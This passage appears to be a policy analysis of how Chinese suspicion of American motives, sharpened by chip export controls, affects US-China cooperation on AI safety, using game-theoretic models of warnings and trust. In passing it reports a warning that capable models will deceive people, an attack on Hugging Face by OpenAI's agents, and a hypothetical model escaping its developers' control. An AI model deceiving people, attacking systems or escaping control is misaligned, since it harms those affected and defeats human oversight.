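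Chen's supervision also makes it less clear what Beijing means when it says it takes AI safety seriously. He used *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. Since he is an intelligence chief, his "security barrier" is presumably meant to stop spies, leaks and political trouble first, and an AI system that escapes control second. Zhang, the ambassador in Moscow, boasted that in 2024 China had been the first country to issue basic security requirements for generative AI. The first risk listed in that standard is content that violates "core socialist values". Chinese officials may be sincere about *anquan* but have different risks in mind from the ones Amodei fears.

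China's own export restrictions make it harder to claim that Beijing objects to such controls on principle. In August 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, citing national security. In December 2024, one day after BIS extended the chip rules, it banned exports of both metals to the United States, again citing security. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced rules on rare earths that extended to products made abroad. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and for AI research with possible military uses. The ministry defended its controls as lawful and, in the same statement, accused Washington of overstretching national security. After Xi and Trump met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year.

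The timing in December 2024 makes retaliation the most likely motive, though the ministry may also have had security reasons. China also has an official doctrine of "holistic" national security. When Xi introduced it in 2014, it listed eleven kinds of security, including economic, cultural and ecological. Officials who have worked under that doctrine have weak grounds for complaining that others define national security too broadly. But the same experience could make their suspicion sincere, because people who have used security reasons for leverage know how easy it is and will expect a rival to do it too.

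State media also supported cooperation in the articles that denounced Amodei. The *Global Times* report listed charges against him, then described AI safety as an important part of global discussions and praised China's role in them. Qi's article attacked both American camps and ended by calling for major economies to coordinate. The editorial took the risk of losing control seriously, and Guo asked all parties to work together in the same reply that accused Amodei of fearmongering. These texts attacked Amodei's motives and his remedy, but none denied that advanced AI is dangerous, even though denial would have been the simplest response to someone accused of inventing dangers to hold China back.

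Someone who believes the charge could have written all of this, since it is possible to distrust the United States and still agree about the danger. So could someone using the charge to bargain, who would want to keep the talks going while demanding more in return for Chinese agreement. Statements in favour of cooperation are also easy to make. Beijing could show more by accepting a burden, such as a limit on a Chinese model or an inspection, while the restrictions stayed in place, or by rejecting a safety measure plainly in its interest only because an American had proposed it. Such a rejection would be better evidence that suspicion does damage, and nothing in the September exchange amounts to one.

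Outsiders cannot see the decisions behind the statements. Washington has never lifted the restrictions as a whole, so nobody knows whether Chinese accusations about American motives would fade if it did. The closest test was the reopening of H20 sales in 2025, but Lutnick's remark about addiction spoiled it. It is also unclear whose beliefs matter. Guo's opinion of Amodei makes little difference to safety, but the opinion of the official who answers an American warning over the incident channel could matter a great deal, and that official has published nothing.

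## What do Chinese scholars and AI researchers say?

Chinese scholars and engineers often write about American AI policy under their own names, and some advise the government or build the models in dispute. Many distrust American motives but still want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. They disagree about how much the restrictions harm that cooperation.

### Do the restrictions rule out cooperation?

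Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecoms and technology policy, came close to saying that American restrictions undermine cooperation on AI safety. In the *Global Times* report on Amodei's essay, he called Amodei's argument contradictory because Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, but also asked for restrictions on chips, computing power and models so that China would fall further behind. Xiang still said that a basic safety consensus among the major AI powers would become more important as AI advanced, and that governments should seek it through dialogue and risk assessment rather than blockades.

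Amodei's two requests can be compatible. Washington can want China to have fewer chips and also want Chinese laboratories to test the models they build, and Beijing can agree to the testing because it protects China too. Xiang's objection is stronger against a limit on the pace of AI development. If both countries had to improve their models at the same slow pace, China would be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

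An article published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) made a more cautious version of the claim. It warned that a cycle of restrictions and counter-restrictions could undermine the AI dialogue that the two governments had agreed to restart. It said Washington wanted to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI while treating China's own advanced AI as a strategic threat. But it also criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks, which left the Americans to shape much of it. If the talks achieve little, the missing agenda may be part of the reason. Suspicion may also explain why the agenda is missing, since a government that doubts the purpose of a meeting has reason to keep its own aims vague.

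Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that specialists in American and Chinese technology policy disagreed when news of the planned talks broke in May 2026. Some argued that a safety dialogue would require Washington to keep or tighten its chip controls, and others that it would require loosening them. According to an analysis by Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, American officials at that month's summit seemed to play down the chip issue and leave themselves room to change their position. The American trade representative called the controls "not a major topic of discussion". Trump and Xi still agreed to resume the dialogue, a small step, but one that shows Beijing did not make lifting the restrictions a condition for talks.

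### Cooperation on a narrower agenda

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, complained in May, before Trump's visit, that Washington had shifted from governing innovation to strategic competition and the language of winning a race. But in the same article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), she called AI safety one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation was still possible, and urgently needed. In September she told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted more restrictions to protect his company from Chinese competition. Her May article came before the essay, so it cannot show whether the essay weakened her support for cooperation, but it does show that she already thought Washington was competing for primacy when she called for cooperation.

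The usual argument for this position is that some risks cross borders. An article from Tsinghua CISS lists AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and large-scale disinformation as fields in which instability in one country can quickly spread to others. China need not trust the United States to accept this argument, only recognise a danger to itself. But a shared danger doesn't settle who should bear the burden of reducing it. Each government would gain most if only the other restrained its laboratories, and if Beijing suspects that Washington wants such a bargain, it will examine any proposal for signs of it.

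Scholars who accept this tend to ask for less. Before the May summit, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one scholar at Tsinghua CISS called a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic". She proposed instead:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems;
- exercises on AI-related risks, which the two sides could run jointly or in parallel;
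- discussions of terminology and of how each side classifies risks;
- ways of communicating about AI-related incidents.

Few of these proposals need much trust. In a parallel exercise, for example, each side can work through the same imagined emergency at home and compare conclusions without showing the other its models. The last proposal needs more trust. The scholar worried that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and explaining that it was an accident prevents retaliation only if the other side believes it. Four months later the two governments agreed on the incident channel, so at least one modest proposal was realistic. Suspicion may be one reason scholars propose so little, though rival powers would struggle to negotiate a sweeping agreement on a fast-moving technology even if they trusted each other.

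Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua CISS, is more optimistic about expanding existing cooperation. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), he wrote that the two countries had made constructive progress on AI even as their technological competition intensified. The newsletter reports that he wanted to build on the two countries' consensus that humans should control nuclear weapons, partly by bringing in other nuclear powers such as the United Kingdom. In a January interview, China-US Focus' *AI Competition and Consensus* (2026), he also raised concerns about technology controls and recommended placing bilateral agreements within wider multilateral frameworks.

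A multilateral agreement might suit a suspicious government, because Washington could not rewrite its terms alone. But the nuclear consensus is easy to extend because neither government had said it wanted to hand nuclear weapons to an AI system. The promise required little of them, so we can infer little from it about whether Beijing would accept a limit on something it does want, such as more capable models.

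### Does China have its own reasons for safety?

If Chinese scientists fear advanced AI for reasons of their own, Beijing may not need to believe American warnings. American evidence of such fears includes *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveys Chinese statements. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The policy scholar Xue Lan, the AI researcher Zeng Yi and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao are among the leaders of CnAISDA, which MIRI describes as China's AI safety institute. MIRI reports that all three have voiced concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. Yao warned that large models would start to deceive people once they were intelligent enough, and he wanted more attention paid to existential risks.

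Yao's warning applies to Chinese models as much as to American ones, and a Chinese laboratory that lost control of its own system would endanger China first. He therefore does not need to decide whether Amodei is sincere. But MIRI has an interest in finding Chinese scientists who would support a halt, and the fact that three of them have expressed concern does not show how much influence they have over the companies or the Party leadership.

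Concern about safety also need not lead to cooperation. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks China's dismissive reply to Amodei hides how much regulation Beijing is already planning. According to the podcast, a major security incident is the most likely thing to persuade Beijing to restrict the open release of powerful models, but China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would then withhold the information that other countries most need.

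Some Chinese experts discount talk of superhuman AI because they doubt the technology. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, has complained that people exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence, has called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Anyone who shares these doubts will probably discount a warning about superhuman AI, whether it comes from Amodei or from Yao. A Chinese expert who dismisses an American warning may therefore doubt the technology rather than distrust the United States.

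### Reactions to Amodei's essay

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher at an institute in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, gave the fullest explanation among the experts in the *Global Times* who saw commercial interest behind the September essay. He said companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is. In his view, once people believe AI will decide national security or the future of civilisation, its makers become "strategic infrastructure", which gives them more political weight, a higher valuation and protection from new competitors.

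This explains why a company might exaggerate, but a company whose product really was dangerous would have the same incentives and could issue the same warning. It also does not account for evidence from outside Anthropic, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Liu Shaoshan himself said that long-term risks deserved serious attention and that safety rules should not be entirely zero-sum.

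He also said the essay put AI safety, national security, industrial competition and commercial interests into the same framework, a complaint that holds even if Amodei is sincere. As a result, Chinese readers who agree with the call for outside evaluators cannot easily endorse the essay without seeming to endorse the chip ban. American readers who object to the chip ban can likewise sound indifferent to safety.

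A few days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the American companies could not mean what they said, because they were "accelerating on every front that matters", including computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. But companies would behave this way whether they wanted only to hold back competitors or wanted everyone to slow down but feared being the only one to do so. Analysts at Fudan CGAIG noticed that Anthropic had said in an earlier report that a pause would work only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could check on one another. They still treated the proposal as part of a safety narrative that Anthropic had begun to build long before. The length of the campaign is poor evidence of the motive, because a company might repeat a warning for years either because it is good marketing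 or because the company believes it.

Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, one of the companies Amodei wants to slow down, described the same trap. He writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations efficiently on a chip. In a blog post on 13 September, translated in part in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, he expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within six months or a year. He reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies would build theirs anyway and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". This is very close to the reason American companies give for not slowing down alone, and it suggests that a Chinese engineer might accept a slowdown that bound everyone.

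But Liu Shengyu did not trust the Americans to run one. He imagined two futures: communism, in which AI makes everyone better off, and the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He expected Anthropic to bring about the second. He wrote that the company's permanent control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that ChinaTalk calls abhorrent. He wanted to give everyone the most advanced AI, openly and cheaply, and said this was why he had joined DeepSeek and stayed.

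Liu Shengyu agrees that advanced AI is dangerous, but he locates the danger in who controls it. He wants companies to publish their weights, which Amodei wants them to guard. Once a company has published its weights, it cannot withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards, so Liu's remedy adds to the danger Amodei fears. Liu's distrust of Anthropic gives him a moral reason to continue with open release, but Amodei's essay cannot have created the practice. DeepSeek was already releasing its models openly, and Liu had chosen the company before Amodei wrote the essay.

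He objects to what he thinks Anthropic would do with the power it wants, but he doesn't accuse Amodei of pretending to fear AI. If his view is typical of Chinese engineers, better evidence that Amodei is sincere would not reassure them and might alarm them more.

According to ChinaTalk's article, Chinese political analysts study company accounts and opinion polls and look for a coordinated plan against China, so they tend to miss how strongly some Americans hold their beliefs. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, its author told a Chinese attendee that Amodei favours export controls because he is committed to democracy and thinks AI will multiply national power. The attendee found this almost too simple to believe. Chinese technologists, by contrast, had long assumed that their American counterparts shared their commercial and utopian hopes. The article reports that they are now concluding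 that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War, and are furious.

Money alone does not explain some of Anthropic's conduct. The company barred the subsidiaries of Chinese companies from its models, which cost it customers, although the ban may also have protected it from distillation. The researcher Yao Shunyu left after less than a year because of the ban and Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation", according to the newsletter asiabits' *Chinese AI star leaves Anthropic over China rhetoric*. He moved to Google DeepMind, another American-owned laboratory, so his objection was to one company's attitude, not to American AI as a whole.

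Chinese technology media had already given commercial explanations for Anthropic's distillation accusations. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes a 36Kr article that called the accusations a lobbying document, timed to help Anthropic in a contract dispute with the Pentagon by invoking the threat from China. Even if this explains the timing, it doesn't show that the accusations were false. Another column cited Anthropic's statement that it could trace queries to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories, and called it an advertisement for open-source AI. This objection is more practical, because a Chinese engineer who uses a closed American model gives the company information about his work, whatever its motives.

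Americans may also be acting out of fear, rather than scheming or strong ideology. Qian, the GovAI researcher who asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning. She thinks anxiety about losing leads people to rely on selective evidence and, for example, mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. If she is right, the security reason for the restrictions is sincere but exaggerated, and Chinese officials who treat it as a pretext are wrong about the motive.

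### What published opinions leave out

Liu Shengyu cut short his description of the communist future because he worried that censors would block the post. The post, which also compared Anthropic to Hitler, was still online five days later, and DeepSeek had neither endorsed it nor asked him to remove it. Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai had covered it sympathetically. Attacking an American company appears to be safer for a Chinese engineer than speculating about China's political future, and an engineer who agreed with Amodei about the Chinese government would have good reason to keep quiet. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes how AI is helping the authorities move from deleting opinions to shaping them in advance.

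Comments under such posts are an even less reliable guide to opinion. ChinaTalk found the tone overwhelmingly supportive on the blog and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two platforms popular with Chinese technologists, where some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist". But the commenters chose to comment, and moderators and ranking software affect which comments other people see, so even thousands of angry replies would not show what share of Chinese engineers is angry.

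University publications have a different bias. Tsinghua CISS takes part in dialogues with American experts, and it collected the essays by Xiao and Sun in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, which is meant to encourage sound interaction between the two countries. Scholars who thought such dialogue pointless would be less likely to take part or contribute essays. Their English articles are also written for foreign readers, and Beijing would like those readers to see China as reasonable. The state tabloids, meanwhile, choose experts who will criticise Washington. We therefore cannot tell from the number of articles whether suspicion or support for cooperation is more common.

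Xiao criticised American motives in her own article as well as in the *Global Times*, so the newspaper did not invent her suspicion, although it printed only her criticism of Amodei and left out her case for cooperation. She wrote both pieces for publication, however, and what she tells officials in private may differ.

A survey could reach people who never publish, but what it measured would depend on the wording. Asking whether the United States restricts chips to hold China back would measure beliefs about motives, and someone who agrees might still support a safety agreement. A more useful survey would describe the same proposal to everyone, such as joint tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons, and tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that it came from Washington and the rest that it came from Beijing. The difference between the groups would show how much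 support the proposal loses when it comes from Washington instead of Beijing. This comparison could not separate suspicion of American motives from general dislike of the United States, and respondents who doubted that their answers were anonymous might give whichever answer seemed safest.

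## Why might suspicion of a rival's motives reduce cooperation on safety?

A survey like that would show how much support a safety proposal loses when it comes from Washington, but not why. Some respondents might think Washington had invented or exaggerated the danger. Others might accept that the danger is real, as the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu does, and still oppose the proposal because they expect the Americans to break the agreement or use it to stay ahead. More evidence of danger could persuade the first group, but it would not ease the second group's fear of being cheated.

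### Warnings that carry less information

Suppose Washington warns Beijing that a type of AI model can escape its developers' control. Before the warning, Beijing thought there was a 30% chance that this danger was real. A sincere American government would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, because honest experts sometimes make mistakes. An opportunistic government that wants Chinese laboratories to slow down regardless of the facts would give it 80% of the time in either case. The numbers in these examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much Beijing trusts American warnings.

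Suppose 300 of 1,000 alleged dangers of this kind are real. If Beijing is 90% sure that Washington is sincere, it should expect warnings about 267 of the 300 real dangers and 119 of the 700 imaginary ones. Since 267 of those 386 warnings would be right, a warning should raise Beijing's belief in the danger from 30% to 69%. If Beijing is only 30% sure that Washington is sincere, it should expect 249 warnings about real dangers and 413 about imaginary ones. The same warning, backed by the same American evidence, should then raise its belief only to 38%.

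Chinese scientists may also have seen worrying behaviour in their own models. If Beijing therefore already puts the chance that the danger is real at 60%, even a US warning it distrusts would raise that estimate to 68%.

| Beijing's confidence that Washington is sincere | Belief after a warning, starting from 30% | Belief after a warning, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 89% |
| 30% | 38% | 68% |

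The effect on cooperation depends on how worried Beijing must be before it acts. Suppose it restricts such models once it thinks the danger is more likely than not. Beijing would then act on a trusted warning if its initial estimate of the danger was about 16% or higher, but on a distrusted warning only if that estimate was about 42% or higher. Suspicion therefore changes the decision only when the initial estimate falls between those figures.

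Beijing would also revise its opinion of Washington once it learned whether the danger was real. If it started out 30% confident of American sincerity and the danger proved real, its confidence would rise only to about 33%, since an opportunist would probably have given the same warning. If the danger proved imaginary, its confidence would fall to 5%, and Washington would need 18 correct warnings in a row to recover. Washington could recover faster by keeping quiet about imaginary dangers, because an opportunist seldom does so, but Beijing would have to notice that Washington had chosen not to warn. Governments may also have trouble telling an averted danger from one that never existed, so even a correct warning can damage the reputation of the government that gives it.

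Here, a sincere government is one whose warnings match the facts, whether or not it wishes China well. A Chinese official who is sure that Washington restricts chips to contain China still has to judge whether it would also lie about a dangerous AI model. Economists and political scientists have studied when a government with selfish motives would tell the truth.

### When a self-interested government would be honest

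Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and the receiver cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender who knows something the receiver needs to know before acting will report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the message can be more informative when their interests are closer. In the extreme cases described in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything, and a sender whose gain is always the receiver's loss can convey nothing.

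In a standard version of the model, which lies between these extremes, a danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Beijing wants its level of caution to match the danger, and Washington always wants Beijing to be 0.1 more cautious than that. Washington cannot credibly report an exact figure, because Beijing would expect it to add a little. It can only report whether the danger is below or above 0.3. If the gap between what the two governments want shrinks to 0.02, Washington can credibly distinguish five levels of danger. If the gap reaches 0.25, no warning is credible.

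A rival who suspects that American warnings are modestly biased should still believe crude warnings but discount fine distinctions. That may be enough trust to communicate that a serious accident has happened, but too little to negotiate a precise limit on what a model may do. Someone who takes the charge of containment literally, as a claim that Washington gains from every Chinese loss, should ignore American warnings altogether. Few Chinese writers who make the charge go that far, since they also say that both countries would suffer from a loss of control over AI.

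In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), political scientist Anne Sartori argued that states have reason to be honest because they will want to be believed later. A state caught bluffing loses credibility, so a state may concede a small dispute to keep its word credible in a large one. She was writing about threats to use force, where events often expose a bluff quickly. A false claim about an AI model could go unexposed for years, and the officials who made it may have left office by then, so the incentive to be honest about AI is probably weaker.

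Washington could rely less on its reputation if Beijing could check its claims about AI risks. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts theories in which the sender can lie freely with theories in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A test that Chinese engineers can repeat on their own models is close to the second situation, so Beijing need not care why Washington published it. A suspicious government might treat a refusal to share the test as a sign that the evidence is weak. That would often be unfair, because a test that shows how a model breaks into computers can also help people do it.

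A warning is also more credible if the sender gives something up to make it. Suppose Washington restricts its own laboratories when it issues the warning, and an opportunist would therefore warn only 20% of the time. If Beijing is still only 30% confident that Washington is sincere, the warning should raise its estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 30% to 51%. Without the restrictions on American laboratories, the estimate would rise only to 38%.

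People may respond less strongly than this calculation implies. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the political scientist Kai Quek ran three controlled experiments on costly signals. Participants assigned high resolve were more likely to send a costly signal of it, but the receivers did not back down as the senders expected. Quek studied threats, but Washington might likewise overestimate how much its sacrifices would impress Beijing.

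### The fear of being cheated

Even if both governments recognize the same danger, each may avoid an agreement because it expects the other to cheat. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained the problem with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit of his own, but if he thinks another hunter will leave to chase a rabbit, he does better to chase one too.

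Suppose the United States and China are considering an agreement to hold back a dangerous kind of model. The table gives illustrative payoffs for Beijing, and Washington's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Washington holds back | Washington races ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Beijing races ahead | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington will hold back. Beijing's expected payoff is 4*p* if it holds back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, if it races ahead. Holding back is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must exceed 2/3. Although both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, a government that is 60% sure the other will hold back should still race ahead.

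Verification can reduce the trust that Beijing needs. If inspectors could catch a secret training run early enough for Beijing to resume its own work, Beijing's payoff from being cheated might be 1.5 instead of 0, and it would need to be only 1/3 sure that Washington would hold back. Whether anyone can inspect AI development that well is a separate question, but Jervis argues more generally that inspection can make cooperation possible between governments that still distrust each other, by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of cheating.

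A government that would lose more from being cheated needs more trust to cooperate. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger by then, so it treated small disturbances elsewhere as threats.

American chip restrictions could put China nearer to Austria's position, because a country short of chips would find it harder to catch up after the other side cheated. If being cheated is worth −2 to Beijing instead of 0, it needs to be 80% sure that Washington will hold back before cooperating. The restrictions could therefore make Beijing less willing to cooperate without changing its opinion of American motives. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this effect from suspicion, but Washington would have to respond differently,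 since an honest explanation of its motives would not make China less vulnerable.

The restrictions could also make a race less attractive to Beijing. Anthropic makes a similar argument, that talks go better when the American lead is large. If the restrictions reduce the value of an unrestrained race from 2 to 1, the trust Beijing needs to cooperate falls from 80% to 75%, which is still higher than it was without the restrictions. Jervis thought this kind of pressure was likely to fail unless it made mutual non-cooperation the other side's worst outcome. He also warned that in the long run such pressure could convince the other side that it faced an aggressor.

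The fear of being cheated can also reinforce itself. In the stag hunt, a hunter who voices his suspicions gives the others reason to think he will leave his post, which makes them more likely to leave theirs. Chinese officials may therefore do some harm by accusing the United States of containment, even if they do so only to bargain. An American negotiator who thinks Beijing believes the accusation will expect Beijing to race ahead, which gives Washington reason to race too.

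### Misreading defensive measures

The restrictions also fit what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another state less safe. *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (Wang 2025) describes an emerging security dilemma between China and the United States over digital technology. The dilemma is worse when officials do not realise that their precautions look threatening.

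Jervis gives the example of a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He added that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt. An American official who is sure that the chip rules are aimed only at the Chinese army can make the same mistake with Beijing's complaints.

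But suspicion is sometimes justified. Jervis also pointed out that British leaders, anxious not to repeat the errors they blamed for the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter and weaken greedy states, but the same policy may frighten insecure states into building up their power. Washington and Beijing each have to decide which kind of state the other is, and either could be too trusting or too suspicious.

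### Building trust in small steps

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how governments can overcome a lack of trust. In his model, a trustworthy government prefers mutual restraint to cheating a restrained partner, and an untrustworthy one prefers to cheat, but neither knows which kind it is dealing with. Kydd found that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to take risks for mutual cooperation that a government planning to cheat would not take.

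His reasoning also shows how large a first agreement should be. Suppose each government thinks the other is 30% likely to be trustworthy, an untrustworthy government values cheating at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, and the other payoffs are as before. The two governments try a smaller agreement before the main one. If the smaller agreement is worth less than about 35% of the main one, an untrustworthy government will keep it in order to cheat on the main one later. If it is worth more than about 55%, even a trustworthy government will be too afraid to keep it. Between those limits, only a trustworthy government keeps the smaller agreement, so each side learns which kind of partner it has.

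With less trust, the first agreement has to be smaller and the margin for error shrinks. At 10% trust, it must be worth between about 10.5% and 11.8% of the main one. In Kydd's theory a suitable first agreement always exists, but negotiators who cannot measure these values could easily choose one that is too large or too small. They could also disagree about how large an agreement is, since a limit that barely affects one side may be a heavy burden on the other.

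Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory in a laboratory game, matching players' incentives to the model as closely as they could. Players with benign incentives were best at recognising one another when the first round had medium stakes, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the theory implied, and even the most convincing signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation substantially, whereas Kydd's theory implies that it should only make the first step smaller. Suspicion may therefore reduce cooperation more than a model of rational governments would predict.

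### Does past conduct matter?

All this reasoning assumes that governments learn about one another from past conduct. Jervis thought they did, and wrote that Bismarck struggled to win cooperation in keeping the peace after 1871 because other powers remembered his earlier aggressions. American conduct on chips could likewise give Washington a reputation for using pretexts, so Beijing would expect American safety claims in general to serve other ends. Some political scientists doubt that such reputations form or matter much.

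In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that people explain an adversary's unwelcome acts by its character and its welcome acts by its circumstances. A Chinese official who thinks this way would see the chip ban as proof of American hostility and the reopening of H200 sales as the result of Nvidia's lobbying. More honest American conduct would therefore do little to reduce his suspicion.

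Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's current power and interests, and largely ignore whether it kept its word before. On his view, Beijing would ask only whether Washington could cheat on this agreement and would gain by doing so. Chinese officials could still be suspicious, but because of current American interests rather than past pretexts.

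Mercer and Press wrote about whether a state will fight. A government can estimate a rival's military strength and its stake in a territory without relying on the rival's word, but it has no similar way to check the rival's reports of behaviour seen inside a private laboratory. A rival's past honesty should therefore matter more for safety warnings than for military threats.

Survey evidence also goes against the strictest version of Press's claim. Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2021) gave people descriptions of countries in a dispute, varied the details at random and asked which side was more resolved. Respondents relied heavily on military capabilities and stakes, as Press would expect, but also on signals and past actions. However, the researchers told respondents about the past actions, which busy officials would have to look up or remember.

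In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), George Downs and Michael Jones accepted that reputations matter but argued that a state has several, because others know that it may value one agreement and not another. A government that breaks a trade deal to please its farmers can still be a reliable military ally. By this reasoning, Chinese officials who watched Washington change its chip policy for money would expect it to do so again, but would learn little about whether it would keep an agreement on testing dangerous models.

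*How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade cooperation* (Schweinberger, 2022) found that a country's reputation on one issue spreads to others, though unevenly. In experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China, reading about broken trade promises made respondents trust the other country less. They reacted more strongly to broken promises than to kept ones, much as one false alarm outweighs one correct warning in the example above. In another part of the study, misconduct on military matters and human rights also reduced support for trade cooperation, while conduct on the environment and culture seemed to matter less.

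In Schweinberger's study, a country's reputation on security affected respondents' views of it on trade. For the chip rules to have a similar effect on AI safety, a reputation formed in security and trade would have to affect views on AI safety, which she did not test. Her result for the environment is no reason to expect AI safety to be exempt, because she measured how environmental conduct affects views on trade, not how trade conduct affects views on the environment.

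### How Chinese and American respondents judge each other

The most direct evidence comes from Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek (2024), who ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people make the mistake Jervis described, in which each side sees its own actions as defensive and fails to notice how they look to the other. They also prompted some respondents to take the other country's perspective, a common remedy for such misunderstandings. They found signs of the mistake in both countries, and Kertzer reports that it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

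Taking the other side's perspective changed the policies that respondents preferred, but often towards escalation. Quek, in a summary for the University of Hong Kong, explains that this can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals. For example, someone who already believes that Washington wants to contain China may imagine American thinking and conclude that containment is the aim. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers on how the two countries perceive each other, also warns of the risks of perspective taking. American officials may therefore make Beijing more suspicious by urging it to look at the chip rules from Washington's side.

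Mark Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that scholars expect to reduce the sense of threat: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the other side's own sense of being threatened. None of the reminders easily reduced it. But a survey reminder takes seconds to read, so this result is weak evidence of what several years of restrained conduct might do.

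*Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports more encouraging results from three waves of an experiment with 6,292 respondents, who considered agreements on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation with China or India. Asking them to see the issue from the other country's perspective modestly raised support, whether the partner was China or India. All of the increase came from people with weak party loyalties. The exercise may have avoided backfiring because the agreements benefited both sides.

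Opinion surveys cannot show what people would do if they could gain by cheating. In *An experimental study of intra- and international cooperation*, Chinese and American university students played one round of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. They also said what they expected their partners to do. The Chinese students cooperated less overall, but this doesn't show that they were more suspicious, because even a player who trusts their partner earns more by cheating.

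Officials will answer any message on the incident channel, so these results from the public matter only if officials think in similar ways. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that political scientists had overstated the differences between them. In another experiment, he and three colleagues found that groups judging an adversary's resolve started with stronger impressions than individuals and changed them less when given new information. Chinese officials assessing an American warning in committee might likewise hold on to their first opinion of Washington.

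Suspicion can also grow for reasons that have nothing to do with the rival's conduct. *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in which people who thought of their country as gaining power saw more threat than those who thought of it as losing power. Its text analysis of American foreign policy documents from the Cold War found the same link between a sense of power and a sense of threat in private deliberations. If this applies to Chinese officials, they may read more hostility into American policy as China grows stronger, even if the policy stays the same.

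### When to expect carry-over

Chinese officials are most likely to extend their suspicion of American chip rules to safety proposals when they think the same interest lies behind both. They have some grounds for thinking so, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the American government, is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules. A warning from scientists in several countries would give them less reason to connect safety with the chip rules.

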